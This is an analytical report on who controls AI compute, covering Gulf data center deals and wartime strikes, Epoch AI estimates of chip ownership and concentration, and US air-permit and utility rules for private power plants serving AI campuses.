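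G42's April 2027 deadline could change who owns the Stargate chips. After that, G42 and Core42 must apply again for approval unless they have become US companies. G42's executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Most of the chips for the full gigawatt will probably arrive after the deadline, since Epoch AI doesn't expect that capacity until 2028. If G42 lost its approval, OpenAI or Oracle could buy the chips instead, because their approval doesn't expire. The host would then be left with the buildings and the power supply.

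Saudi Arabia has no comparable status. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who also works at the advisory firm McLarty Associates, told Fortune that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) separates legal sovereignty over AI, which comes from jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. The UAE supplies the campus's electricity and has jurisdiction over it, but American companies will run the data centers and Washington can cut off new chips, which puts much of the operational control outside the country. This weakens the idea that energy-rich countries will control frontier AI.

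### The attacks on Gulf data centers

In late February 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE directly, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon moved computing work to other regions and advised customers to consider doing the same. Its services in the region were still disrupted in September. Epoch AI notes that these were not AI data centers, but they were the first American commercial data centers that a military attack put out of service.

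Iran then published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. In April its armed forces released a video that threatened the Stargate UAE AI campus and showed its location. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran had already targeted.

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, mostly stopped, which cut the export income that pays for Gulf investment. According to CSIS, four oil producers, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, together lost about 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity, and strikes in Qatar halted its production of liquefied natural gas. Pure Data Centre Group, a private developer, paused investment decisions in the region, but the Canadian investor Brookfield went ahead with a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

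### Three readings of the war

CSIS argues that the war made Gulf governments doubt whether siding with Washington had protected them or made them targets. The UAE, which had tied itself most closely to the United States and Israel, suffered more than its more cautious neighbors. CSIS reports that the Amazon infrastructure serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for US forces, and that nobody had meaningfully consulted the Gulf governments. CSIS expects these governments to seek more independence but keep investing in technology.

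Soliman thinks the attacks failed because they did not change the Gulf's capital, energy or location. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by May 6, and Gulf defenses stopped about 95 percent of them. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centers is feasible. But about 400 got through, and a few of those disrupted Amazon's services for months. Soliman also concedes that Iranian attacks on power plants, which had not happened on a large scale, would threaten the region's cheap electricity far more seriously.

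The argument from geography applies mainly to running models, not training them. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds from the US East Coast. The difference matters for some services, but a user who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer would hardly notice it.

Epoch AI, writing in April, expected the war to matter little for AI worldwide. It doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centers, since the region has about 2 percent of the world's economic output and a small workforce. It disagreed with Soliman about energy, citing a researcher's finding that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States. It thought losing Gulf investment could do more harm than losing the sites, but it put that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year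 in an industry that may soon spend more than $1 trillion.

Events since then support parts of each account. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans and would probably spread the 5 GW across the country instead of putting it all on one campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. The first phase would go ahead with some changes, and G42 said work was proceeding as planned. The new plan fits Soliman's recommendation in May to spread out the sites, but it gives up part of the campus's appeal, which was having several gigawatts in one place. Each site will need its own power connection, and training one model across several sites is harder.

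CSIS's prediction of greater independence has not come true in the UAE so far. The July rule rewarded the country for helping the United States in the war, and G42 is considering an American majority owner. In November, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, so the war has not cut off their money. Saudi Arabia's tighter budget fits Epoch AI's concern better.

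### New developers or new sites

So far these deals have given existing frontier developers new places to build. The named users of the largest projects are OpenAI and xAI, and the companies with open-ended access to chips in the UAE are all American. Anthropic is not on the list, which may give OpenAI and xAI a small advantage over it there.

The hosts also train their own models. Humain released an Arabic and English chatbot in 2025, and Abu Dhabi and Qatar have made similar moves. These models serve a regional market and do not compete at the frontier, but a lack of power doesn't explain why. At the preliminary rate of 100,000 chips a year, G42 could buy about as much compute in one year as the first phase of Stargate UAE will contain. Measured in H100-equivalents, that is more than xAI's Colossus 1 had when it opened. G42 appears to have chosen to supply OpenAI rather than train a frontier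 model itself.

Gulf money probably affects the number of developers more than Gulf electricity does. Epoch AI cites a leaked 2025 memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would seek Middle Eastern investment despite moral reservations because the region had "easily $100B or more" to offer. If that money helps Anthropic or another company keep up with Google, it makes the industry less concentrated, wherever the data centers are. The same funds could back a newcomer, but its chips would still have to come from the United States, and installing them in the Gulf would require US approval.

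## Ownership data: which companies and countries hold AI compute

If private power concentrates frontier AI, data on who holds the chips should eventually show it. Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates, with separate figures for which companies own AI chips and which developers use them. Both sets of estimates end in December 2025, when few private power plants were running, so they are more useful as a baseline for the next few years than as a test of the effect of private power.

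### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. A Google-designed TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. The table divides that total among owners, using Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and related estimates. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold 71 percent, and the row for the last three is that share minus Google's and Meta's.

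| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | About 7 million | 34% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% |
| Chinese companies, recorded purchases | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | About 3 million | 17% |

Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing chip makers' revenue by average prices to estimate how many chips they sold, then assigning the chips to buyers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and analysts have estimated how that half is split. Epoch AI estimates that for most of 2025, Microsoft accounted for 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue, Meta for about 13 percent, Amazon and Google for about 9 percent each, and Oracle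 for 7 to 8 percent.

A share of revenue slightly understates a share of chips, because the largest buyers get a discount. If they make up a fraction h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys more chips than the average dollar by this factor:

(1 − h × d) / (1 − d)

With h at one half and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Capital spending provides a rough check. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but this would have meant that Meta spent a smaller share of its capital budget on Nvidia chips in 2025, in the middle of an AI buildout. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share.

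The method credits all of Colossus 2 to xAI, although outside investors own part of it, and rates chips by their specifications rather than their performance on real work. An early release of the data put the five hyperscalers at about two thirds of world compute, up from about 60 percent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI (2026) then found that it had counted about a million of Oracle's H100-equivalents twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Removing the duplicates shrinks the world total by about 5 percent, which raises the five companies' share by about three points.

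### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three developers with the most compute, own almost none of it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until it added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab use part of what their parent companies own. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 and earlier years, in millions of H100-equivalents.

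| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 4.5-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 3.8-fold |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 5.7-fold |
| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 4.0-fold |
| xAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 3.0-fold |

The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. The xAI figure is the best supported, since SpaceX has published the size of its two campuses. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converts the company's disclosed 1.9 GW into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A second method, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The two methods disagree more for 2024, at 0.38 million and 0.51 million.

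DeepMind's figure is closer to a guess. Google had about 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and says that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Some of that half runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. The estimate is:

3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

Here 0.35 is DeepMind's assumed share of the cloud half, and 0.57 is its assumed share of the rest. Google has published neither number. Meta's figure depends on a similar assumption about how many of its chips it uses for recommending posts and advertisements rather than for its AI lab.

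The list is also limited to American developers so far, because Epoch AI (2026) knows that part of the industry best, but Epoch believes these five had the most compute in the world.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025, and the five developers had 38 percent of them. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were operating, and their share could be near half. Epoch AI judges that it was probably under half. The remaining compute went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models, and companies running models that anyone can download.

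A shortage of grid power limits how fast new capacity can open, but the chips outside the five already have electricity. A well-funded newcomer can get compute by outbidding the current users of those chips instead of building a power plant. However, long contracts prevent much of this, and rental prices have risen.

### How concentrated the five are

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. A monopoly scores 10,000. A market of N equal firms scores 10,000/N, so five equal firms score 2,000. Treating the five developers' compute as the whole market gives:

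28.45² + 25.84² + 19.42² + 16.26² + 10.04² ≈ 2,220

That is as concentrated as a market of four and a half equal firms. The estimated index for the end of 2024 is about 2,195, so it hardly changed in a year when the amount of compute roughly quadrupled.

The uncertainty is much larger than that change. If each developer could be anywhere within its 90 percent range, the 2025 index could be anywhere from about 2,060 to about 2,810. Either extreme would require several estimates to be wrong in a particular direction at once, so the true value is probably much closer to the middle.

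The index also depends on who counts as a competitor. The same five firms contribute only about 325 points when their shares are calculated out of 16 million operating H100-equivalents. That figure is better for judging how hard compute would be to buy, while 2,220 is better for judging how evenly the leaders are matched.

### Testing the claim on 2024 and 2025

The hyperscalers' share of world compute rose by eight points, and private power plants cannot have caused the increase. Apart from xAI's turbines, the only plant on Cleanview's June list that was running by the end of 2025 was the 132 MW plant in Virginia. It could power at most about 100,000 H100s, while the five hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100-equivalents. The trackers have missed plants before, but they would have had to miss dozens of this size to change this conclusion.

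Google's share of world AI compute rose by roughly five percentage points in 2025, nearly all of it from chips it designed. Its stock of TPUs grew from 0.92 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 3.73 million a year later, while the world total roughly tripled. TPUs rose from about 14 percent of world compute to about 19 percent, and Google's share from Nvidia chips stayed at around 6 percent. Meanwhile, Nvidia's other customers were catching up with the hyperscalers. Nvidia said that customers outside its top five led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

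A power shortage could still have helped the hyperscalers, because they already had connected sites and long relationships with utilities, while a newcomer joining the queue in 2024 had neither. If it did, scarce power concentrated compute, but it favored companies with grid connections over companies with generators. The ownership figures cannot separate this effect from that of the hyperscalers' larger budgets.

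CoreWeave's growth suggests that the grid advantage was not overwhelming. Although it is a fraction of Microsoft's size and developers everywhere were complaining about power, it disclosed an increase in operating capacity from 360 MW at the end of 2024 to 850 MW a year later. It added 260 MW of that in the last quarter.

Chip sales are another indirect test. Epoch AI argues that customers will not keep buying chips they cannot install, so strong sales mean the industry probably had no severe bottleneck recently. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter ending in January 2026 was 75 percent higher than a year earlier. CoreWeave also cut the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it from about three months to a few weeks. But buyers may stock up for a while to secure their place in line, and Nadella described uninstalled chips at Microsoft only two months before that quarter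 ended.

xAI supplied more of its own power than any other developer, but it had the least compute of the five at the end of 2025 and probably grew the slowest that year. Its share of the five developers' total fell from 14 percent to 10 percent. Private power was clearly not enough to put xAI ahead of rivals who rented grid-powered chips. The ranking doesn't show that its turbines were useless, though. xAI was founded in 2023 and might have had a fraction of that compute without them, but nobody can observe how much it would have had if it had waited for the grid.

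### What would count as an effect by 2028

Compute will probably become more concentrated in the next few years even if power is plentiful, because revenue is becoming more concentrated. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is roughly tripling each year. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. A rising share for the leaders would therefore be weak evidence that power constraints are concentrating compute.

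The Herfindahl index alone is also too blunt to reliably show the loss of an entire developer. If xAI dropped out and the other four kept their compute, the index would rise from 2,220 to about 2,620, which is still within the range of uncertainty for 2025.

Better evidence would have to be something that a power shortage produces and a revenue boom does not:

- **More compute for the same money.** Developers with private plants would add compute sooner than grid-dependent developers that spend as much. There is enough variation to look for this. xAI relies heavily on its own turbines, while Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates that on-site gas will supply about 25 percent of the power that Anthropic has contracted at specific sites. The group campaigns on data center pollution, but its count is built site by site.
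- **Idle chips in the wrong places.** Epoch AI assumes that chips take between half a quarter and two quarters to go from sale to operation. If the delay grew to a year at companies waiting for the grid and stayed short at companies with generators, power would be the obvious explanation.
- **Capacity that owners keep from rivals.** If SpaceX took back the chips it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic's total compute then fell or stalled, that would be the exclusion the claim describes. If Anthropic replaced them within a few months, it would be close to the opposite.

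The figures for the end of 2027 will be the first to reflect much private capacity, and even then the effect may be small. The evidence from 2026 so far is mixed. By the middle of the year, SpaceX's two campuses held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and xAI had about 1.1 million of them after the first Anthropic lease, nearly twice what it used in December. That growth is fast, but not obviously faster than its rivals'. SpaceX has also signed a smaller lease with the startup Reflection AI, at $150 million a month. At the price Google pays per chip, that would rent about 18,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier fleet, but the lease does give a new developer access to self-supplied compute.

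The claim would be doubtful if developers that get most of their power from the grid kept pace through the end of 2028 with those that supply their own, particularly if the grid ran out of spare capacity that year, as Holbrook and colleagues expect.

### China, Europe and the United States

Comparing countries seems like a natural way to test the same idea, because their power supplies differ far more than those of five American companies.

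| Region | Data center capacity, end of 2026 | Power supply | AI compute and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56 GW | Waits of years in crowded regions | Home of the five hyperscalers and the best closed models |
| China | Over 24 GW | Ample | About 5% of compute in recorded purchases; best open-weight model about three months behind |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 GW | Slow or expensive grids in much of Europe | Few frontier developers |

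The capacity figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) and include data centers that do no AI work. They are less certain for China, where published estimates differ by a factor of 15.

In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, an analyst of China's power sector, said that the country's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent. American regional grids usually have about 15 percent. The gap is probably smaller if the Chinese figure counts wind and solar at full nameplate capacity, but it would still be large. Fishman said that China treats AI data centers as a convenient way to use up surplus power.

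China is short of advanced chips because the United States restricts their export. Its recorded purchases come to just over 5 percent of world compute, and that share has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought in between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 7 and 13 percent. At the top of that range, all Chinese companies together would own slightly more compute than Meta.

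*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the 60 or so largest AI data centers that were running or under construction in July. One of China's largest is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with up to 286 MW of IT capacity for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger has roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's compute with about 30 percent of its power capacity, which implies about a quarter as much compute per watt. To match Colossus 2 with the same equipment, Horinger would need around 4 GW. China could supply that more easily than most countries, so cheap power partly makes up for inefficient chips, but Huawei would also have to make more than ten times as many chips for the site.

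Chinese developers have nonetheless stayed close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models whose weights anyone can download with the best closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's own index shows an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026.

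These gaps depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4 and has fallen further behind since, because time has passed without a new release. The measure also covers only public models, and the leading labs may have had better ones in private.

Even so, a country with perhaps a tenth of the world's AI compute trails the best public models by about three months, which suggests that a country's share of compute is a poor guide to the quality of its models. Catching up takes fewer resources than leading because a follower already knows which methods work. Benchmark scores also don't measure how many people a developer can serve, which a shortage of chips would hurt most.

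Europe has the opposite mix from China. It can buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia lists France, the Netherlands and Britain among the main customers for its "sovereign AI" sales, which were 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. But its grids are slow to connect large sites, and its industrial power is expensive. None of the five developers is a European company, but Europe also has no hyperscaler of its own and much less private money for AI, and either could produce that result even with a perfect grid. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and trains its models on Google's data centers elsewhere, so expensive local power did not prevent a frontier lab from developing there.

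These comparisons suggest that plentiful electricity is not enough to put a country in the lead, because China has it and does not lead. They also suggest that a strained grid does not rule out leading, because the United States has one and leads. The comparisons are almost no help in estimating how much power supply matters, because only a few countries are competing and they also differ in chips, money and law. China is an especially poor test because US export controls cut off the chips that its surplus power could have run.

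The ownership figures are based on a company's nationality, not the location of its computers. Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi count as American, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers do not count as Chinese. A country can therefore supply a lot of power to AI and barely appear in the data.

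## Permits and utility law: who regulates a private power plant

A campus that leaves the public grid is no longer subject to most electricity regulators, but it becomes a large source of air pollution, which brings it under the authority of other regulators.

| Decision | Campus supplied by the grid | Off-grid campus |
|---|---|---|
| When power arrives | Utility and grid operator | Developer and its suppliers, once they have permits |
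| Price of power | Mostly the state utility commission | Private contract |
| Cuts in an emergency | Grid operator | The site's own operator |
| Pollution from making the power | Air agencies where the utility's plants are | Air agency where the campus's plant is |
| Gas supply | Mostly the utility's concern | FERC for an interstate pipeline, a state agency for one within the state |

Sites that generate their own power but keep a grid connection answer to both groups. *Data Center Private Power* (Farney, 2026) describes utilities and regulators still working out who should pay for the public grid that these sites can still draw on.

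### How air permits work

Air agencies judge a plant by its potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release in a year of running at full output. For gas generators, the pollutants that matter most are nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form smog, and carbon monoxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the main rules, and state or county agencies usually apply them. Holbrook and colleagues describe these tiers:

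- Portable engines: an engine that stays on a site for less than 12 months can count as "nonroad" equipment, which needs no permit as a fixed source.
- Minor sources: a plant below all the major thresholds needs a construction permit from the state or county, usually after at least 30 days of public comment.
- Major sources in areas with clean air: a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any one pollutant must install the best available controls and model its effect on local air. It usually has to supply a year of monitoring data too. The law gives the agency a year to decide once the application is complete, but there are no national data on how long these reviews take.
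- Major sources in polluted areas: where the air already fails a federal standard, the threshold starts at 100 tons and can fall to 10. The plant must meet the lowest achievable emission rate and pay for cuts at other sources nearby, at 1.1 to 1.5 tons for each ton it adds.

A plant that could emit 100 tons also needs a federal operating permit. The developer has up to 12 months after startup to apply, so the permit shouldn't delay first power.

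Holbrook and colleagues show how quickly a large plant reaches 250 tons. They assume that a plant with pollution controls emits 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour. A 250 MW plant running all 8,760 hours of the year makes 2.19 billion kilowatt-hours and emits 219 million grams of NOx, or 241 US tons of 907,185 grams each. The plant size that reaches 250 tons is:

250 × 907,185 ÷ 0.10 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 259,000 kilowatts, or 259 MW

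At the same rate, the lower thresholds correspond to much smaller plants.

| NOx threshold, tons a year | Where it applies | Plant size that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Areas that meet the federal standards | 259 MW |
| 100 | Northern Virginia, Phoenix | 104 MW |
| 50 | Chicago, Salt Lake City, Las Vegas | 52 MW |
| 25 | Dallas, Houston | 26 MW |
| 10 | Areas with extreme ozone pollution | 10 MW |

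A 1 GW plant would emit about 970 tons. Its developer can avoid the major-source review by buying cleaner equipment or by accepting a binding cap on fuel or running hours, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. If the cap is later relaxed, the plant must go through the full review as if it were new. Splitting the plant in two helps only if the regulator agrees to treat the halves as separate sources.

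The thresholds also favor less efficient plants. The EPA applies a 100-ton threshold to combined-cycle plants but a 250-ton threshold to simple-cycle turbines, which burn more gas for the same electricity. Training runs can also cause extra pollution, which the permit application has to account for. Many turbines keep their emissions low only above roughly half of full load, and a sudden drop in computing can push them below that.

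### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI brought trailer-mounted turbines to Colossus 1 in 2024 and ran them at first without an air permit, on the ground that they were temporary. In June 2025 the NAACP, the civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. Shelby County issued a permit for 15 turbines the next month.

The county had no say over Colossus 2's power plant, which is across the state line in Southaven. Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines there for up to 12 months under a state exemption for temporary units. In March 2026, the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. At the illustrative rate of 0.10 grams, a plant that size would emit about 1,160 tons of NOx a year, more than four times the major-source threshold.

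The temporary exemption is legally weak. Holbrook and colleagues explain that the federal exemption for portable equipment covers only engines. A federal emission standard applies to any turbine that burns at least 10 million British thermal units of gas an hour, enough to generate roughly 1 MW, and the EPA confirmed this in a January 2026 rule. Mississippi relied on its own rule, and a challenge to that decision was pending in federal court in September 2026. A ruling against xAI could bring fines and limit the use of similar turbines elsewhere, but it probably would not cancel the permit for the permanent plant.

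Fines may not deter a developer in a hurry. The maximum federal penalty is about $124,000 a day for each violation, or $45 million over a year. Courts rarely impose the maximum, but if a court counted each of a few dozen turbines as a separate violation, the maximum could pass $1 billion. A gigawatt campus would lose several times that in a year without power.

xAI could choose between regulators on either side of the state line, and the exemption let it run turbines during the review. Later developers can still choose a state, but relying on temporary turbines is riskier now that the EPA has issued its rule. They can still use portable gas engines for up to a year.

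### Project Jupiter's two designs

Project Jupiter is the campus in southern New Mexico where Oracle plans 1.3 GW of IT capacity for OpenAI. In November 2025, its developer applied for permits for two gas plants, East and West. West was to have 54 turbines totaling about 1,677 MW, and East was to be larger. East could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the developer asked for a cap of 248.90 tons, 1.1 tons under the major-source threshold.

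The New Mexico Environment Department first ruled the applications incomplete, as KANW (2025) reported. It also decided that it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, a cut of less than 2 percent for East. The department then accepted the applications and announced that it intended to issue the permits. If the two plants had been counted as one source, their combined limit of 490 tons would have been almost twice the threshold.

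More than 7,000 public comments followed. Two state lawmakers asked for a hearing, and the environment secretary, James Kenney, agreed and postponed the decision from April 22 to July, according to Source NM. The developer then gave up on turbines. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Administrative Record Index* (2026) lists a 648-page application for a new plant, dated April 27, the day the developer withdrew its earlier applications.

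The new plant would use Bloom Energy fuel cells and emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, 92 percent less than the turbines. It would also release 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). That is about twice what the city of Albuquerque emits. Under a 2014 US Supreme Court decision, greenhouse gases alone cannot make a plant a major source, so a very large source of carbon dioxide can qualify for a minor-source permit.

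The state was both the plant's regulator and a supporter of the project. In a February 2025 memorandum with BorderPlex Digital Assets, one of the campus's developers, New Mexico said it "desires the development and construction" of the company's campuses. News From The States reported that the hearing officer moved the hearing from October to September at the developer's request. Opponents asked for his removal, and he stepped aside.

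In August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit proceeding. New Energy Economy, a clean-energy group, had argued that a hearing was premature because regulators had not yet approved the pipeline that would supply the plant. *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding* (Willis, 2026) reported that the court also suspended an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, supported the challenges (Salas, 2026, *NM attorney general files support for petitions challenging Project Jupiter*). On September 1 the justices refused to let any part of the case resume. On September 17 they unanimously lifted the stay and rejected the challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

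The court's decision did not settle the technical questions. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in new modeling. The next day, Oracle and the developer proposed a revised design. In their press release, WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*, they put the cut in greenhouse gases at more than 3 million tons a year and credited the department's questions and public comments.

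The department had until November 23 to decide on Project Jupiter's air permit, but the developer waived that deadline. Regulators also sought to postpone the hearing set for December 7, according to Willis (2026), *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline*. The deadline passed before any hearing, and a decision is unlikely before 2027. Gentin (2026), *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*, noted that the developers had never before asked for a delay and that the finished buildings still had no power.

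Gas supply, rather than the air permit, may be holding the project up. The pipeline company Transwestern was due to deliver gas on August 15, but it had no approved route and moved the date to February 2027. It needs FERC's approval first. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full supply in mid-2028. If they are right, a permit issued early in 2027 would delay the campus only slightly. Project Jupiter avoided waiting for a grid connection, but its schedule still depends on a federal energy regulator.

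### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, the cloud company that agreed to supply Microsoft with 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, also planned to burn gas on site. After permitting delays, it switched to 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells under a 10-year power agreement, citing faster deployment and easier permits.

A gas plant is particularly hard to permit in New Jersey. The whole state fails the federal ozone standard, so the NOx threshold is at most 100 tons a year. A 300 MW gas plant at the illustrative rate would emit about 290 tons a year. If Nebius's fuel cells are as clean as those planned for Project Jupiter, 328 MW of them would emit about 5 tons, which is below even the threshold for the most polluted areas.

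### Choosing a state and facing its residents

Developers can pick among states with very different procedures, and their results have varied just as widely.

| Plant | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant | Texas | Permit 26 days after the application arrived |
| xAI, 1.2 GW of turbines | Mississippi | Permit about eight months after xAI's affiliate bought the site, with temporary turbines running in the meantime |
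| Amazon, 72.9 MW of fuel cells | Ohio | Air permit issued, then appealed by the city of Hilliard |
| Nebius, about 300 MW | New Jersey | Gas plan dropped for fuel cells |
| Project Jupiter, 2.45 GW | New Mexico | No permit a year after the first applications |

Texas also has an advantage in pipelines, because a developer building one inside the state answers mainly to a single agency, the Texas Railroad Commission. Crusoe filed with it for its own line to the Abilene plant. Federal rules on crossing rivers still apply, and the owner of a purely private pipeline cannot force landowners to sell, so one refusal can require rerouting the line.

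The quick Texas permit was a standard permit, for which the state writes the conditions in advance and checks that the equipment meets them. The rules are stricter in Dallas and Houston, where the 25-ton threshold applies, so a developer who wants a large plant of ordinary engines has good reason to build far from both cities.

In New Mexico and New Jersey, regulators and residents mostly changed the plants rather than stopping them. Their involvement cut Project Jupiter's planned NOx emissions by 92 percent and later its planned greenhouse gas emissions by about a third. Delaying a campus of its size by a year would cost about $6.5 billion even on the Carnegie Endowment's low estimate, so opponents have bargaining power even if the state eventually issues the permit. But these cases include only projects that continued. There is no record of developers who chose another state after a first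 conversation with local officials, or of those who never found a site.

For frontier developers, the choice of state has so far mattered more than the strictness of any one regulator. xAI got its power by crossing a state line, and OpenAI has other campuses in Texas while it waits for New Mexico. A company with a single site could not make up for the delay this way.

### State electricity law

Air permits cover a plant's pollution, while state utility law determines whether a private company may supply a data center with electricity. A company that generates power for its own use usually faces few obstacles, but one that sells power to a neighbor may legally become a utility under the state commission's authority. This distinction affects competition because xAI built its plant for itself, while OpenAI and Meta buy from suppliers such as VoltaGrid and Williams. Where the law makes private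 sales difficult, developers that can afford to own a plant have an advantage over those that need to rent one.

Ohio removed much of that obstacle with House Bill 15, in force since August 2025. A large customer there may take power directly from a plant that mainly serves it, without using the utility's wires, even if another company owns the plant. The developer still needs an air permit and, for plants of 50 MW or more, approval from the state's siting board, both of which Amazon's fuel cells in Hilliard needed.

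New Mexico's House Bill 93, also passed in 2025, mainly aims to improve the grid but provides for private microgrids. The state's utilities must get a rising share of their power from renewable sources and reach carbon-free electricity by 2045. Private microgrids may burn gas until then, so a plant as large as Project Jupiter's can run on fossil fuel despite the state's strict climate law.

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, sets conditions for customers of 75 MW or more that want to join the grid. They must pay study fees and disclose duplicate requests, and the grid operator can make them cut their use or run backup generators in an emergency. Governor Abbott's pause and audit have since put new grid connections on hold, which makes a private plant with no grid connection more attractive.

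Senate Bill 6 also created a co-location rule to stop data centers from taking power plants away from the public. It applies when a data center wants to share a connection with a plant that was already supplying the grid in September 2025. The two sides must notify ERCOT, and the state's Public Utility Commission reviews the arrangement. Some arrangements are exempt, and others are approved automatically if the commission doesn't act in time. The rule doesn't cover new plants built for a data center.

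In May 2026, the commission approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County and a 760 MW data center. Under both arrangements it had approved by then, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power when ERCOT asks, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. The data center can use an existing plant instead of waiting for turbines, and the public can still use the plant's power during shortages.

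### Federal rules and the White House

FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, while states regulate sales to final customers. An off-grid plant with one customer next door involves no interstate transmission or wholesale sales, so FERC's main authority is usually over the gas pipeline. FERC has more influence over campuses that stay connected to the grid.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to the transmission system. This was contentious because states have long controlled how customers connect. FERC responded mainly through its June 2026 orders to the grid operators. It still has to decide whether the reforms they proposed in reply are enough, and the effect on waiting times will not be clear until operators begin using them.

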